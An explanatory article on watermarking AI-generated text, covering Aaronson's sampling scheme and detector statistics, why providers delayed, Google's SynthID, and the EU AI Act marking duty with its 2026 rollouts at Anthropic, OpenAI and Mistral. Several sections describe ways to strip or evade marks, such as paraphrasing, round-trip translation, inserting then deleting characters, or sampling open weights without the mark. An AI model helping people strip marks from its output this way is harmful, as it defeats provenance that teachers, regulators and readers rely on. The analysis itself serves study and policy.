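# Whether AI providers watermark their outputs, and the problem of open-weight models

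## How a text watermark works and why it needs the provider

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the words that a language model produces. Readers do not notice it, but a program called a detector can find it by using a secret number, the key, to score a passage for the pattern. The mark is meant to show that a passage came from a particular model. Whether the mark is there depends on the provider, the company that develops the model and offers it to others. A hosted model runs on servers that the provider or a cloud partner controls, and users receive only its outputs. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters (the weights), run the model on their own hardware and alter it. Most providers left text watermarks out of their products until 2026, when they were added to Claude and ChatGPT to comply with a European Union duty. Open-weight models remain the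 hard case, partly because of how the mark gets into the text.

### Tokens and sampling

A language model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. At each step, the neural network takes in the text so far and outputs a probability for every token that could come next. A separate, much simpler piece of software picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and feeds the longer text back into the network. Picking the token is called sampling. Scott Aaronson, the computer scientist who designed a watermark at OpenAI, uses the example "The ball rolls down the" in Axios' *AI expert Scott Aaronson on fighting plagiarism* (2025). He puts the chance that "hill" comes next at 90%. Other words share the remaining 10%, so the software occasionally picks one of them.

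Because of this randomness, the same prompt gives different text on different runs. The temperature setting controls the amount of randomness. At zero, the software always takes the most probable token, so the output is fixed. At any higher setting, most steps keep some randomness, which a watermark can replace with choices that only look random.

### Aaronson's project at OpenAI

In *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk he gave in November 2022, shortly before ChatGPT came out, Aaronson described the watermark as his main project in the first five months of his leave from the University of Texas at Austin. He worried that students would hand in GPT's essays as their own, that propagandists would flood blogs with plausible comments supporting Russia's invasion of Ukraine, and that someone might imitate another person's writing to incriminate them. Nearly every misuse he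 could think of required hiding GPT's involvement, so a single tool might make all of them harder. Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, had already built a working prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough for a reasonable signal, but OpenAI never released the watermark.

Instead of watermarking its output, a company that controls the server could store everything the model writes and look up any suspect passage. Aaronson acknowledged this option in the lecture and said that cases involving law enforcement might even require it. He worried about privacy, since a service for checking whether GPT wrote a passage may reveal what other people have been using GPT for. He also pointed out that a database cannot distinguish text that GPT alone composed from text that anyone would produce, such as a list of the first hundred primes.

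In April 2023 Aaronson discussed the same subject with Daniel Filan, host of the AI safety podcast AXRP. Filan asked whether the company could store only scrambled fingerprints of its outputs, the way websites store passwords. That fails if a student takes one paragraph out of three or changes a few words, because the fingerprint no longer matches. Searching for shared snippets would catch such edits but bring back the privacy problem. Aaronson also doubted that training a second AI to recognise machine prose would work. Language models are built to write what a human would write, so such a classifier should get worse as the models get better.

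### The scheme step by step

The lecture only outlined the method, but Aaronson stated the exact rule in the interview with Filan. For each candidate token, the rule uses p, the probability that the network assigned to it, and r, a number between 0 and 1 that the server computes from the key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate itself. The function that produces r is pseudorandom, which means that anyone with the key gets the same r every time, but the values look random to anyone without it. The server then picks the token with the largest r^(1/p).

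Suppose only two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the key gives them r values of 0.5 and 0.9. The first token's score is 0.5^(1/0.7), about 0.37. The second's is 0.9^(1/0.3), about 0.70, so it is chosen despite its lower probability. The r values would differ with other preceding words, and the first token would usually be chosen.

A token with probability 0.7 is chosen exactly 70% of the time. Let x be a token's r^(1/p). To someone without the key, r is uniformly random, so the chance that x falls below a level t is t^p. If a token with probability p has an x of t, it is chosen when every other token's x falls below t. The chance of that is the product of the other tokens' individual chances, which is t^(1 − p) because their probabilities add up to 1 − p. The density of the token's own x at t is p × t^(p − 1). Multiplying this by t^(1 − p) gives p at every t between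 0 and 1, so the total chance of being chosen over that range is p.

The watermark therefore doesn't reduce the quality of the text. Aaronson explained in a later talk, *Theory and AI Alignment*, that the scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the software uses them. Statisticians call this method Gumbel-max sampling, and Goldwasser presents it under that name in *Watermarking Notes*. One side effect is that the same prompt always leads to the same answer, because the key fixes r. A provider can mix in some ordinary random picks to vary the answers, but this weakens the watermark.

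### What the detector adds up

The detector uses the text and the key. It doesn't need the prompt or the model's probabilities, as Aaronson said in the comments under his 2022 lecture. It recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1 − r)), which is small for most values of r and rises steeply as r nears 1. In the example above, the winning token had an r of 0.9, so it adds 2.30 to the score.

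The detector needs many tokens, because an unmarked token has an r of 0.9 or more one time in ten, so one high value proves nothing. In unmarked text, the r values are random, and each token adds 1 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 1. A passage of 200 tokens averages 200, with a standard deviation of about 14. If the operator will accept a false positive rate of 1%, meaning that the detector wrongly flags one unmarked passage in a hundred, the threshold is about 2.33 standard deviations above the average, near 233.

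Marked text scores higher because the rule favours tokens with a high r, especially when several tokens are plausible. When two tokens are equally likely, the server takes the one with the larger r, and the larger of the two scores averages 1.5. When one token is certain, the server picks it whatever its r, so the average stays at 1.

| Choice at every step | Average score per token | Average for 200 tokens |
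|---|---|---|
| One token is certain | 1.00 | 200 |
| Two tokens, 99% and 1% | 1.05 | 210 |
| Two tokens, 70% and 30% | 1.45 | 290 |
| Two tokens, equally likely | 1.50 | 300 |
| Four tokens, equally likely | 2.08 | 417 |

If marked passages score 300 on average, they are typically more than four standard deviations above the threshold, and the detector will almost never miss one. The operator could cut the false positive rate to one in a million, which raises the threshold to around 270, and still catch most of them. If they average 210, the detector misses nearly all of them. At 200, it cannot distinguish marked from unmarked text because their scores are the same.

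Longer passages are easier to detect, but the length needed rises sharply when the model has few choices. The surplus from the mark grows in proportion to the number of tokens, while the noise grows only with its square root. If the model chooses evenly between two tokens at each step, the average marked passage reaches the 1% threshold after about two dozen tokens. If one token has a 99% probability at each step, it takes about 2,300. Aaronson proved more generally, as he described to Filan, that the number of tokens needed grows with the inverse square of the average entropy per token (a measure of how open the model's choices are) and only logarithmically with the confidence required. His example of text too predictable to watermark was a list of the first 200 primes, where perhaps the spacing leaves a little freedom. Much computer code and many short factual answers are presumably closer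 in predictability to that list than to a short story.

### Edits, translation and paraphrase

Each r depends on a short run of tokens, which was five in the 2023 version, counting the new one. If the run were only one token long, the key would favour the same words everywhere and a reader might notice, but changing a single word would spoil the scores of hundreds of tokens if runs were 500 long.

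When runs are five tokens long, light editing does little harm to the watermark. Replacing one token disturbs at most five runs. If a student changes ten scattered tokens in the 200-token passage that scored 300, up to 50 runs fall back to the unmarked average of 1 and the total drops to about 275, still far above 233. Reordering whole paragraphs disturbs only the runs at the joins.

Aaronson conceded in the 2022 lecture that if someone uses another AI to paraphrase GPT's output, "we're not going to be able to detect that." The paraphrase consists of new runs of tokens whose r values are unrelated to the original choices, so the score falls back to around 200. The paraphrasing model can be weaker than the one that wrote the text. A student could also ask for a term paper in French and put it through Google Translate, an attack Aaronson told Filan he did not know how to stop. When Axios raised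 the matter, he defended the scheme by saying that most academic cheaters make little effort. That is a fair argument about students, but a much weaker one about the propagandists on his original list, who could set up automatic paraphrasing once and use it on everything.

### Who can apply the mark, and who can find it

The scheme operates outside the neural network, in the sampling step. Aaronson called it a sort of wrapper and liked that he could prove theorems about it without understanding what goes on inside the model. But the watermark is present only if whoever runs the sampling step chooses to add it. For a hosted model such as ChatGPT, that is the provider, and users cannot switch the watermark on or off because they have no access to the sampling code. Someone who downloads a model's weights runs the sampling step themselves. They can use ordinary random sampling to get unmarked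 text of the same quality, without breaking any cryptography. Even if the provider publishes watermarking code with the weights, the user can leave it out.

Like Aaronson's rule, the other well-known design of the period, by Kirchenbauer and colleagues, depends on the provider. It sorts the vocabulary into green and red tokens and, according to Wang's university lecture slides, slightly raises the probability of green tokens before sampling. This changes the model's probabilities, which Aaronson's rule does not do. But both methods act between the network's output and the choice of token, so whoever controls that step can omit the watermark.

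Detection also depends on the provider, because nobody can compute r without the key. A teacher with a suspicious essay has to ask the company that holds the key to run the test. The test detects only that company's marked output, so an essay from a competitor's model scores like human prose even if the competitor has its own watermark. The teacher, or a police officer with a letter that helped a terrorist attack (the case Filan put to Aaronson), also has to trust that the company ran the test and reported the result honestly.

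If OpenAI published the key, anyone could run the detector, but a cheat could keep adjusting a text until its score dropped below the threshold, and a rival could write something vile, watermark it and blame the company. Aaronson would have preferred a scheme with two keys, a public one for checking and a private one for marking, but said in 2023 that he did not know how to build one.

### What Aaronson said about other providers and public models

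In the prepared part of his lecture, Aaronson explains the scheme and treats the watermark as something OpenAI would add to its own product. The points that watermarks need every provider's cooperation and that open models escape them came up afterwards, in his answers to the audience, though people sometimes credit them to the lecture itself.

One listener asked what incentive competing companies would have to build safer AI. Aaronson answered that watermarking, if it proved inexpensive and didn't reduce quality, might become an industry standard that any company wishing to look responsible would adopt. He compared it to robots.txt, a file website owners use to ask search engines not to index their sites, which the major search engines follow. But he said some safety measures make sense only while a few companies are years ahead of everyone else and all agree to behave well. In a "free-for-all",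 he said, such measures become harder, and perhaps impossible without government regulation. He cited Stable Diffusion, an open-source image model that people were already using to make pictures that OpenAI's DALL-E refused to make. That example concerned content filters, but the same reasoning applies to watermarks.

Another listener asked whether watermarking could win in the long run. Aaronson said an indelible mark would be especially hard to achieve if the AI's code and parameters were public, because people might easily modify the AI to remove the watermarking. His own scheme relied crucially on OpenAI controlling its servers. He asked what one would do in a world where anyone could build a text model as good as GPT, and left the question open. A reader called Jair put it more bluntly in the comments, saying that anyone with access to GPT's code could easily defeat a watermark that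 was only a wrapper.

Jair also asked whether training could put the mark into the parameters. Aaronson raised the same problem with Filan five months after the lecture and said he did not know how to solve it; he knew only how to put a wrapper around a model. In February 2024, in *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, he told his audience that sufficiently knowledgeable and motivated people would be able to remove the mark or "produce outputs that aren't watermarked to begin with." His most direct remark on cooperation came in 2025, when he told Axios that every company is leery of watermarking "unilaterally".

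He does not say in any of these places that a watermark is useless unless all providers join in, and that does not follow from how the mechanism works. A single provider can mark and recognise its own hosted output without anyone's help. But if only one provider uses watermarks, a missing watermark does not show that a person wrote the passage, because the writer may have used a different model.

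## Why most providers held back text watermarks before 2026

Eight months after Aaronson's lecture, seven American companies promised the White House that they would mark AI content. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists this promise as the fifth of eight voluntary commitments. The companies agreed to develop "robust provenance, watermarking, or both, for AI-generated audio or visual content", along with tools for checking whether a particular item came from their systems, but the commitment does not mention text.

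The accompanying fact sheet had broader wording. *Detecting AI fingerprints* (Srinivasan, 2024) quotes its phrase "robust technical mechanisms to ensure that users know when content is AI generated", which could mean any kind of content. DW's *AI* (2023), a news report from the day of the announcement, listed text among the media that the companies would mark. But the commitment as written did not require a company to mark its chatbot's prose. It also applied only to models more powerful than any then available, and only to systems that a company introduced after it had developed its marking method.

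Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House's voluntary AI commitments in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. Nobody monitored compliance, and there was no penalty for failing to comply. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored all 16 companies on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. They averaged 53% across the eight commitments and 92.2% on the commitment to mark AI-generated content. Many got full marks on that commitment only because they made no audio or image models. The eight companies that made such models averaged 83.9%, and Apple scored zero. OpenAI scored 100%, although it had a working text watermark that it had not released.

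### OpenAI's unreleased tool

*OpenAI has a "highly accurate" ChatGPT text detector* (2024), published by The Decoder, summarises a Wall Street Journal report of 4 August 2024 on that watermark. OpenAI's staff had reportedly debated the project for about two years, and the watermark had been ready for about one. Releasing it was reportedly "just a matter of pressing a button". According to internal documents, the method was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had written enough new text. That figure is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the passages and the false positive rate.

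The Journal also described two surveys from April 2023 (quoted by Simon Willison, 2024). In a worldwide survey commissioned by OpenAI, people supported an AI detection tool by four to one. In a survey of ChatGPT users, 69% believed that such technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% expected to use ChatGPT less "if it deployed watermarks and a rival didn't".

Many retellings leave out the end of that sentence. The Journal's own opening paragraphs, which OODA Loop reproduces, say only that the technology would turn off nearly a third of loyal users, and the Columbia Journalism Review repeated that version. With the condition included, the figure estimates what OpenAI stood to lose by watermarking before its competitors, not how many users would object if every chatbot had a watermark. The Journal was also summarizing internal documents, so the questionnaire may have been worded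 differently. And many people who say they would use a product less don't follow through, or they cut back without leaving.

The two surveys are compatible because they covered different people and different questions. Detection mostly helps people who receive text, such as teachers and editors, while people who generate it risk exposure. Public support has stayed high since. In a spring 2026 poll for JUST Capital's *Why 93% of Investors Support AI Watermarking*, 81% of the American public said companies should use a watermark to mark AI-generated content.

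OpenAI responded on the day of the Journal's report, in an update to its May post *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024). The company confirmed that the method existed and called it highly accurate, even against localised changes such as some paraphrasing. But users could defeat it by translating the text, rewording it with another model, or asking ChatGPT to insert a special character between all the words and then deleting those characters. In a scheme like Aaronson's, the server would compute each r from text with the extra characters, while the detector would compute it from text without them, so the values would not match.

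OpenAI also worried that a watermark could stigmatise AI as a writing aid for non-native English speakers. This problem differs from the bias of other AI detectors, though Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* likened the two. A detector that judges style may mistake a foreign student's own prose for a machine's. A watermark detector looks only for the key's pattern, so the people at risk are mainly those who did use ChatGPT, perhaps only to polish their English, and whose readers then think less of them.

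A third reason was that even a low false positive rate produces many errors if people test enough text. At one error in 10,000, a detector that checks 100 million human passages wrongly flags 10,000 of them. Such errors are a serious problem for schools, though the operator can reduce them by raising the threshold and refusing to judge short passages. False positives seem a better argument for restricting the detector than for leaving out the watermark.

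These weaknesses only partly explain the delay. OpenAI was already attaching metadata to its images while acknowledging in the same post that people could remove it, so ease of removal alone had not stopped the company from releasing a mark. OpenAI said it had put audio and images first because they were widely considered riskier. The Journal's sources described a more commercial conflict between the company's commitment to transparency and its wish to attract and keep users. Willison traced the technical and commercial objections to the same fact, that several companies offered capable models. A determined cheat could use an unmarked one, which in his view made watermarking "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage".

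### Why nobody wants to mark alone

A simple game shows how this can keep companies from watermarking even when they would all prefer that everyone did. Suppose two providers, A and B, sell similar chatbots and each decides whether to watermark its text. Running the watermark costs 1 point of profit. A provider earns goodwill worth 2 points if it watermarks alone and 4 points if both do, since detection is more useful when it covers more of the market. If only one provider watermarks, it loses users worth 10 points to the other. The numbers are invented, but the result depends on the ranking of the outcomes rather than the exact values.

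| | B marks | B does not mark |
|---|---|---|
| **A marks** | A gains 3, B gains 3 | A loses 9, B gains 10 |
| **A does not mark** | A gains 10, B loses 9 | Neither gains or loses |

If B does not watermark its text, A does better by not watermarking either, because it gets 0 points instead of losing 9. If B does watermark, A still does better without a watermark, because it gets 10 points instead of 3. B faces the same choice, so neither watermarks, even though both would be better off if both did. A promise to watermark together doesn't solve this, since either company gains 7 points by breaking it. A penalty of more than 9 points for leaving text unmarked would make watermarking the better choice in every case. The White House commitments had no penalty and did not ask for text watermarks.

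The outcome depends heavily on how many users would switch. If those users were worth only 2 points, A would still lose 1 point by marking alone, so neither company would want to go first. But once B marked, A would get 3 points by joining in and 2 by staying out, so neither would want to stop once both had started. This is close to the voluntary industry standard that Aaronson hoped for. If the users who switched were worth less than 1 point, a company would profit from marking alone.

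If a third chatbot or an open-weight model has no watermark, A and B might each lose users worth 5 points to it, even if they both watermark. That would turn their gain of 3 into a loss of 2, so they could decide against watermarking even if they trusted each other completely.

Researchers have described the same incentives without giving figures. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), in *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, argue that early adopters risk losing users, especially if competitors offer unmarked alternatives. Aaronson gave Axios the same reason for companies' reluctance to go first. Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday also argue that companies can win much of the goodwill just by announcing a watermarking project. *LLM Watermarking as Big Data Provenance* (2026) adds that the organisation paying for the mark may not be the one that benefits from checking it. OpenAI's user survey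 does give figures, but they record users' intentions, so none of this evidence shows how many would actually leave.

### Google's exception

Google watermarked the text of its Gemini chatbot anyway. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (May 2024) announced that the company was extending its SynthID marking system to text. No law required this at the time, and the White House commitments covered only Google's audio and images.

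*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, Nature, 2024) explains the method, called tournament sampling. Like Aaronson's rule, it changes only how the software picks a token. The server draws a group of candidates according to the model's probabilities, so a likely token may enter several times. A simple version has eight candidates and three rounds. For each round, a function of the key and the last four tokens gives every candidate a 0 or a 1. The server pairs the candidates at random, picks a 1 over a 0, and breaks ties at random. The winner of the last round becomes the next token.

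To find the watermark, the detector recomputes these 0s and 1s and takes their average, which is about 0.5 in unmarked text. Suppose the model is evenly split between two tokens. Half the time, the two candidates in a first-round pair are the same token, and the winner averages 0.5. The other half, they differ, and the winner has a 1 three times out of four, which raises the first-round average to 0.625. Each later round adds less because the surviving candidates are more alike, but the extra rounds still help, and Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30. As long as each match has two candidates, a token's chance of winning, averaged over the random values, equals the probability the model gave it.

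Google tested whether users would notice a text watermark. It sent a random share of Gemini queries to a watermarked model and an equal number to an unmarked one, then compared the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across about 20 million responses. The thumbs-up rate was 0.01% higher with the watermark and the thumbs-down rate 0.02% lower, and neither difference was statistically significant. In a smaller test, raters compared marked and unmarked answers to 3,000 questions and showed no significant preference on grammar, relevance, correctness, helpfulness or overall quality. The watermark also added little delay, raising the time per token on Google's open-weight model Gemma 7B from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

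By late 2024, a provider could not reasonably say that text watermarks were too slow or made the writing worse. But the experiment did not address the fear behind OpenAI's survey. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but it is weak evidence of whether they would stay with a chatbot that made their essays traceable. Google may also have kept the risk of losing users low by restricting detection. According to Nemecek and colleagues, checking text from a deployed model requires its watermark settings, which outsiders can get only by applying. A student has little reason to leave Gemini over a mark that the teacher cannot check. In the game, restricting detection reduces the number of users who switch, perhaps so far that a provider loses almost nothing by being the only one to mark its text, but it also removes much of the benefit to the teacher.

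The watermark was also fragile. Nemecek and colleagues generated five passages with SynthID-Text on an open Google model, and the detector recognised four. GPT-4o then wrote a paraphrase and a summary of each passage, and the detector recognised none of these ten versions. Five passages are too few to estimate a detection rate, but the result agrees with what Aaronson had said about paraphrasing. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledged the same weakness and wrote that text watermarks need coordination among the companies that run the models.

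Google released its text-watermarking code in October 2024 for other developers to use, but text watermarking did not become widespread. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Watermarking* (July 2025) compared companies, listing image metadata for OpenAI and finding no marking for some of the others.

### Images and audio

Providers were much more willing to mark images. The usual method was Content Credentials, the signed metadata standard of the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). When someone generates a picture, the software attaches a record of which tool made it and what edits followed. The company signs the record with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. If a forger changes the record, the check fails. Aaronson had wanted text watermarks that only the company could add but anyone could check. This is easier with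 metadata because the signature is attached to the file and doesn't have to be hidden in the content.

Metadata is easy to lose. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) lists uploads, file format changes, resizing and screenshots among the things that can remove or break it. A picture without Content Credentials might therefore be a photograph or a screenshot of an AI image. Susser, Thickstun and Vidan (2026) point out in *From Forensics to Ecosystems* that missing metadata becomes suspicious only if people attach it to everything, including genuine photographs.

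OpenAI began adding Content Credentials, a type of metadata, to DALL-E 3 images in early 2024 and joined C2PA's steering committee that May. By August the metadata also recorded edits. In May 2026 OpenAI added Google's SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer interface. SynthID puts an invisible signal in the pixels that can survive a screenshot, while the metadata holds more detail about where the image came from. OpenAI also opened a public tool that checks for both. If the tool finds neither, the result is inconclusive. On 31 July 2026 the company extended SynthID and the tool to audio.

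Images and audio have more room for a hidden signal than text does. In the same small test that defeated SynthID-Text, Nemecek and colleagues tried Meta's PixelSeal on five images, and the detector recognised all ten altered copies. The comparison somewhat favours images, because the alterations were compression and added noise, which are milder than rewriting a passage. The competitive risk was also smaller, because several large rivals were using the same standard. Wang and colleagues found that six of the eight White House signatories with audio or image models were on C2PA's steering committee. Smaller companies were less consistent. *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* (2025) surveyed 50 widely used image generators and found adequate watermarking in only 38%.

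In its August 2024 update, OpenAI said it was also considering signed metadata for text, and that this method would have no false positives. A signature can prove where an intact document came from, but people usually copy just a paragraph of a chatbot's answer into an essay, an email or a comment box, which leaves the metadata behind. A student can therefore hide the source without having to remove anything. For copied text, the mark has to be in the choice of words, and OpenAI did not put one there until October 2026, when it began watermarking text in the EU to comply with the AI Act.

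## The EU marking duty and the watermarks it brought into Claude and ChatGPT

OpenAI made the change because of Article 50(2) of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. This marking duty requires providers of systems that generate audio, images, video or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format and make it detectable as artificial. It applies to any company that offers such a system in the EU, wherever the company is based. Unlike the White House commitment, it explicitly covers text.

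The marking also has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable "as far as this is technically feasible". Providers may take into account the limits of each type of content, the cost and the state of the art. These allowances concern only how well the marking works, and the sentence that requires marking contains none of them. A provider can therefore defend a weak text watermark by pointing to the state of the art, but would find it harder to defend having none.

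The duty does not apply to the extent that a system only assists with standard editing or does not substantially change the user's input or its meaning. Uses that the law authorises for detecting or prosecuting crime are also exempt. The Commission's guidelines also exclude source code, according to *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (Cornelißen, 2026).

Systems that reached the EU market on or after 2 August 2026 had to comply from the first day. A later amendment, the Digital Omnibus, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. Ball (2026) pointed out in *Your AI Content Is Getting a Hidden Watermark* that most of the chatbots people used that summer had the later deadline.

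Under Article 99 of the Act, a breach can cost a provider up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. In the game between providers A and B, a large enough penalty made marking the better choice whatever the other company did. A fine of 3% of turnover may not exceed what a provider could lose to a rival that doesn't watermark. But the duty also binds rivals, which probably matters more than the size of the fine, because it leaves users who dislike watermarks with fewer places to go.

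### What the Code requires

The Act lets providers choose the technique. For guidance, the EU published the final *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) in June, drafted by independent experts under Kalina Bontcheva and Anja Bechmann. The European Commission describes it as a voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance. Signing is not conclusive proof of compliance, and a company that doesn't sign has the same duty under the Act and must demonstrate compliance in some other way.

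Signatories must mark most content with both signed, time-stamped metadata, such as Content Credentials, and an imperceptible watermark in the content itself. The drafters required both because no single technique met all four of the Act's requirements. Free-form text, such as a chatbot answer that someone pastes into an email, cannot carry metadata, so it needs only the watermark. Text in a PDF or Word document can carry metadata, so it needs both.

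Very short text is exempt, but free-form text longer than 200 tokens (roughly 150 English words) needs a watermark. The drafters accepted that a watermark would be less reliable at that length than in very long text. The difference in reliability depends on how predictable the text is.

The robustness requirement is harder to meet. Marks should withstand typical processing, which under the Code includes synonym replacement, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Paraphrasing removes the only mark that copied text has, so a provider has to rely on the duty applying only as far as is technically feasible. The Code also calls for low error rates but gives no figure. Signatories test against their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. They may also log their output, the alternative that Aaronson had considered at OpenAI, but logs alone do not satisfy the Code.

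Signatories must offer a free detector, though those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge a reasonable fee for bulk use. If the public may see the content, the detector must normally be public too. Free-form text is an exception because unreliable results could mislead people, so signatories may limit detectors for it to verified experts with a legitimate need, including regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and educational organisations. This restriction is meant to last only until more reliable detectors emerge.

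Even with access, a teacher with one suspicious essay would have to try each company's detector in turn. The Code therefore requires signatories to make their detectors work together by 2 February 2027. They can adopt a common method for sending queries to the right detectors, put a publicly readable signpost in the content that shows which detector to use, join a shared detection service, or use another comparable solution.

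The choice affects the number of errors. If a teacher runs a human-written essay through ten independent detectors, each with a 1% false positive rate, the chance that at least one flags it is 1 − 0.99^10, or nearly 10%. A signpost would make most of those tests unnecessary, but anyone who can read it can also see whether an edit has removed it.

### How Anthropic, OpenAI and Mistral apply the mark

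Anthropic signed the Code and began marking Claude's output on 2 August 2026. Simons (2026) reported in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* that the company based its watermark on Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text. The watermark adds no hidden characters or extra tokens. Reece (2026) quotes the company's analogy for the watermark, in which Monopoly players take their moves from a book of the digits of pi instead of rolling a die.

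The 3 December version of Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists 19 models that watermark text, from Claude Opus 3 to Claude Fable 5.2. The mark applies worldwide, in Anthropic's own products and when customers use supported models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The document does not explain why Anthropic marks text outside the EU. One advantage is that a passage generated in Canada is already marked when it reaches a reader in France.

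On six of the older models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or the top_p and top_k settings, which restrict sampling to the most likely tokens. A developer can therefore weaken the watermark on these hosted models without access to the sampling code.

OpenAI chose a narrower rollout, which it announced on 5 October in *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*. Eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex would get a watermark in the EU "over the coming weeks", according to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI did not specify which outputs were eligible. The deadline for systems already on the market fell eight weeks after the announcement. Developers using OpenAI's models in their own software through the API could turn the watermark on for selected models anywhere in the world. Users in the EU can easily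 avoid a regional watermark by asking someone elsewhere to run the prompt.

The French company Mistral signed the provider section of the Code and launched its marking on 2 December, the day the transition ended. According to Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency*, text marking is always on in its assistant, Vibe, even when Vibe is running another company's model. Marking is off by default in the API because some customers may prefer a different tool. Relying on the Commission's guidelines, Mistral does not mark source code. Anthropic, however, includes its coding tool, Claude Code, among the products it watermarks.

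| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 August 2026 | October 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Own assistant | On worldwide | On in the EU, in stages | On |
| API | On for supported models | Customer's choice | Customer's choice |
| Access to the text detector | Eligible organisations and some business customers | Approved researchers and expert organisations | Public |

Making an API watermark optional does not necessarily break the law, because the duty falls on whoever provides the finished system. A company that builds a customer-service chatbot on OpenAI's API and offers it in the EU has to turn the watermark on or mark the text in some other way. But this arrangement relies on many smaller companies knowing they have the duty, whereas Anthropic's customers get the watermark automatically.

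Google already had SynthID-Text in Gemini. Mistral wrote that nearly every major provider had announced similar efforts, but it was referring to generated content in general, so its statement does not show that the others watermark their prose.

### How well OpenAI's watermark works

OpenAI calls its method textGrain. Xiang Li, first author on its technical report, explained the idea to China Science Daily (2026) using a sentence about the weather in which the model is evenly split between "warm" and "cold". Half of the possible keys raise the chance of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still appears half the time.

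Unlike Aaronson's rule, textGrain leaves part of the choice to chance even when the key is fixed, and OpenAI sets a limit, measured in entropy, on how much randomness the watermark may remove. An even choice between two words has an entropy of 1 bit. In Li's example, the watermark changes the odds to 70% and 30%, which lowers the entropy to 0.88 bits, so it removes 0.12 bits, while Aaronson's rule would remove the whole bit.

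The extra freedom weakens the signal. A simple detector would count how often the text contains the word the key favours, which would be 70% of the time in marked text and 50% in unmarked text. After n choices, marked text would contain on average 0.2n more favoured words than unmarked text, where the count has a standard deviation of 0.5√n. The average marked passage reaches the threshold for a 1% false positive rate after about 34 choices, compared with about two dozen under Aaronson's rule. These numbers apply to Li's simplified example, not to the strength that OpenAI uses in ChatGPT.

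OpenAI tested the real detector at a target false positive rate of 1%. In unedited text on psychology, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages, which are near the Code's minimum length, and about 95% of 400-token passages. Detection was "substantially lower" in mathematics, where there are fewer ways to word a step.

In the test behind the widely reported 17% figure, the detector recognised 92% of 400-token passages when they were unedited, 66% after synonyms replaced a tenth of the words and 17% after synonyms replaced a quarter. Shorter passages would presumably be harder to detect. The decline is steep because each change can spoil several scores. If each score depends on a run of five tokens, as in Aaronson's 2023 version, randomly changing 10% of the tokens would leave 59% of the runs intact, and changing 25% would leave 24%.

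Mistral reported stronger results in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. At a false positive target of 0.1%, its detector found 91–95% of watermarked 256-token outputs. Mistral uses the same Gumbel-max sampling as Aaronson but picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request, so a repeated prompt can produce different answers. In Mistral's tests, this method detected more watermarked text than SynthID-Text and textGrain at a comparable loss of variety. OpenAI found that textGrain matched or exceeded the alternatives it tested, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for that comparison at launch. Each company's tests favored its own method, so an independent test on the same texts would be more informative.

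### Objections from users and critics

Some users worried that a watermark would make Claude choose worse words. The blogger Sean Goedecke replied that this misunderstands the method, because Claude would write "grey" instead of "overcast" just as often without the watermark. Google's experiment on Gemini supports him, and OpenAI found no practically meaningful drop in its Astra model's benchmark scores. A more realistic drawback is less variety between answers to the same prompt, which both textGrain and Mistral's method try to limit.

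The risk of false accusations depends on how many of the tested texts contain the watermark. Suppose a school checks 1,000 essays of 200 tokens each, and 100 are marked. At an 80% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate, the detector finds 80 of the marked essays and wrongly flags 9 of the other 900. If only 10 essays are marked, it finds 8 and wrongly flags about 10, so most of the students it flags did nothing wrong. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors but miss more marked essays. Li said that a positive result should only prompt a human review, and OpenAI cited the risk of errors when it kept its detector off the public web.

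A correctly detected watermark can also mislead readers about how much Claude wrote. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, objected that Claude marks text it has only proofread, although the Act exempts standard editing and the Commission gives grammar correction as an example. Anthropic warns that a detected mark means only that Claude may have processed the text. The exemption does not forbid marking such text, and Anthropic has a practical reason to do so. If asking for proofreading turned the watermark off, a student could avoid it by describing a complete rewrite as proofreading.

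Watermarking is probably harmless in Stan's example of a proofread email. A model that corrects grammar mostly copies its input, so almost every token is close to certain and carries hardly any watermark signal. A short email with two corrected commas should score about the same as unmarked text. Translation is a bigger problem because the model chooses every word. An essay written in Polish and translated into English by Claude can have a strong watermark even though every idea is the writer's own. OpenAI's earlier concern about non-native English speakers is therefore more convincing than the complaint about grammar checks.

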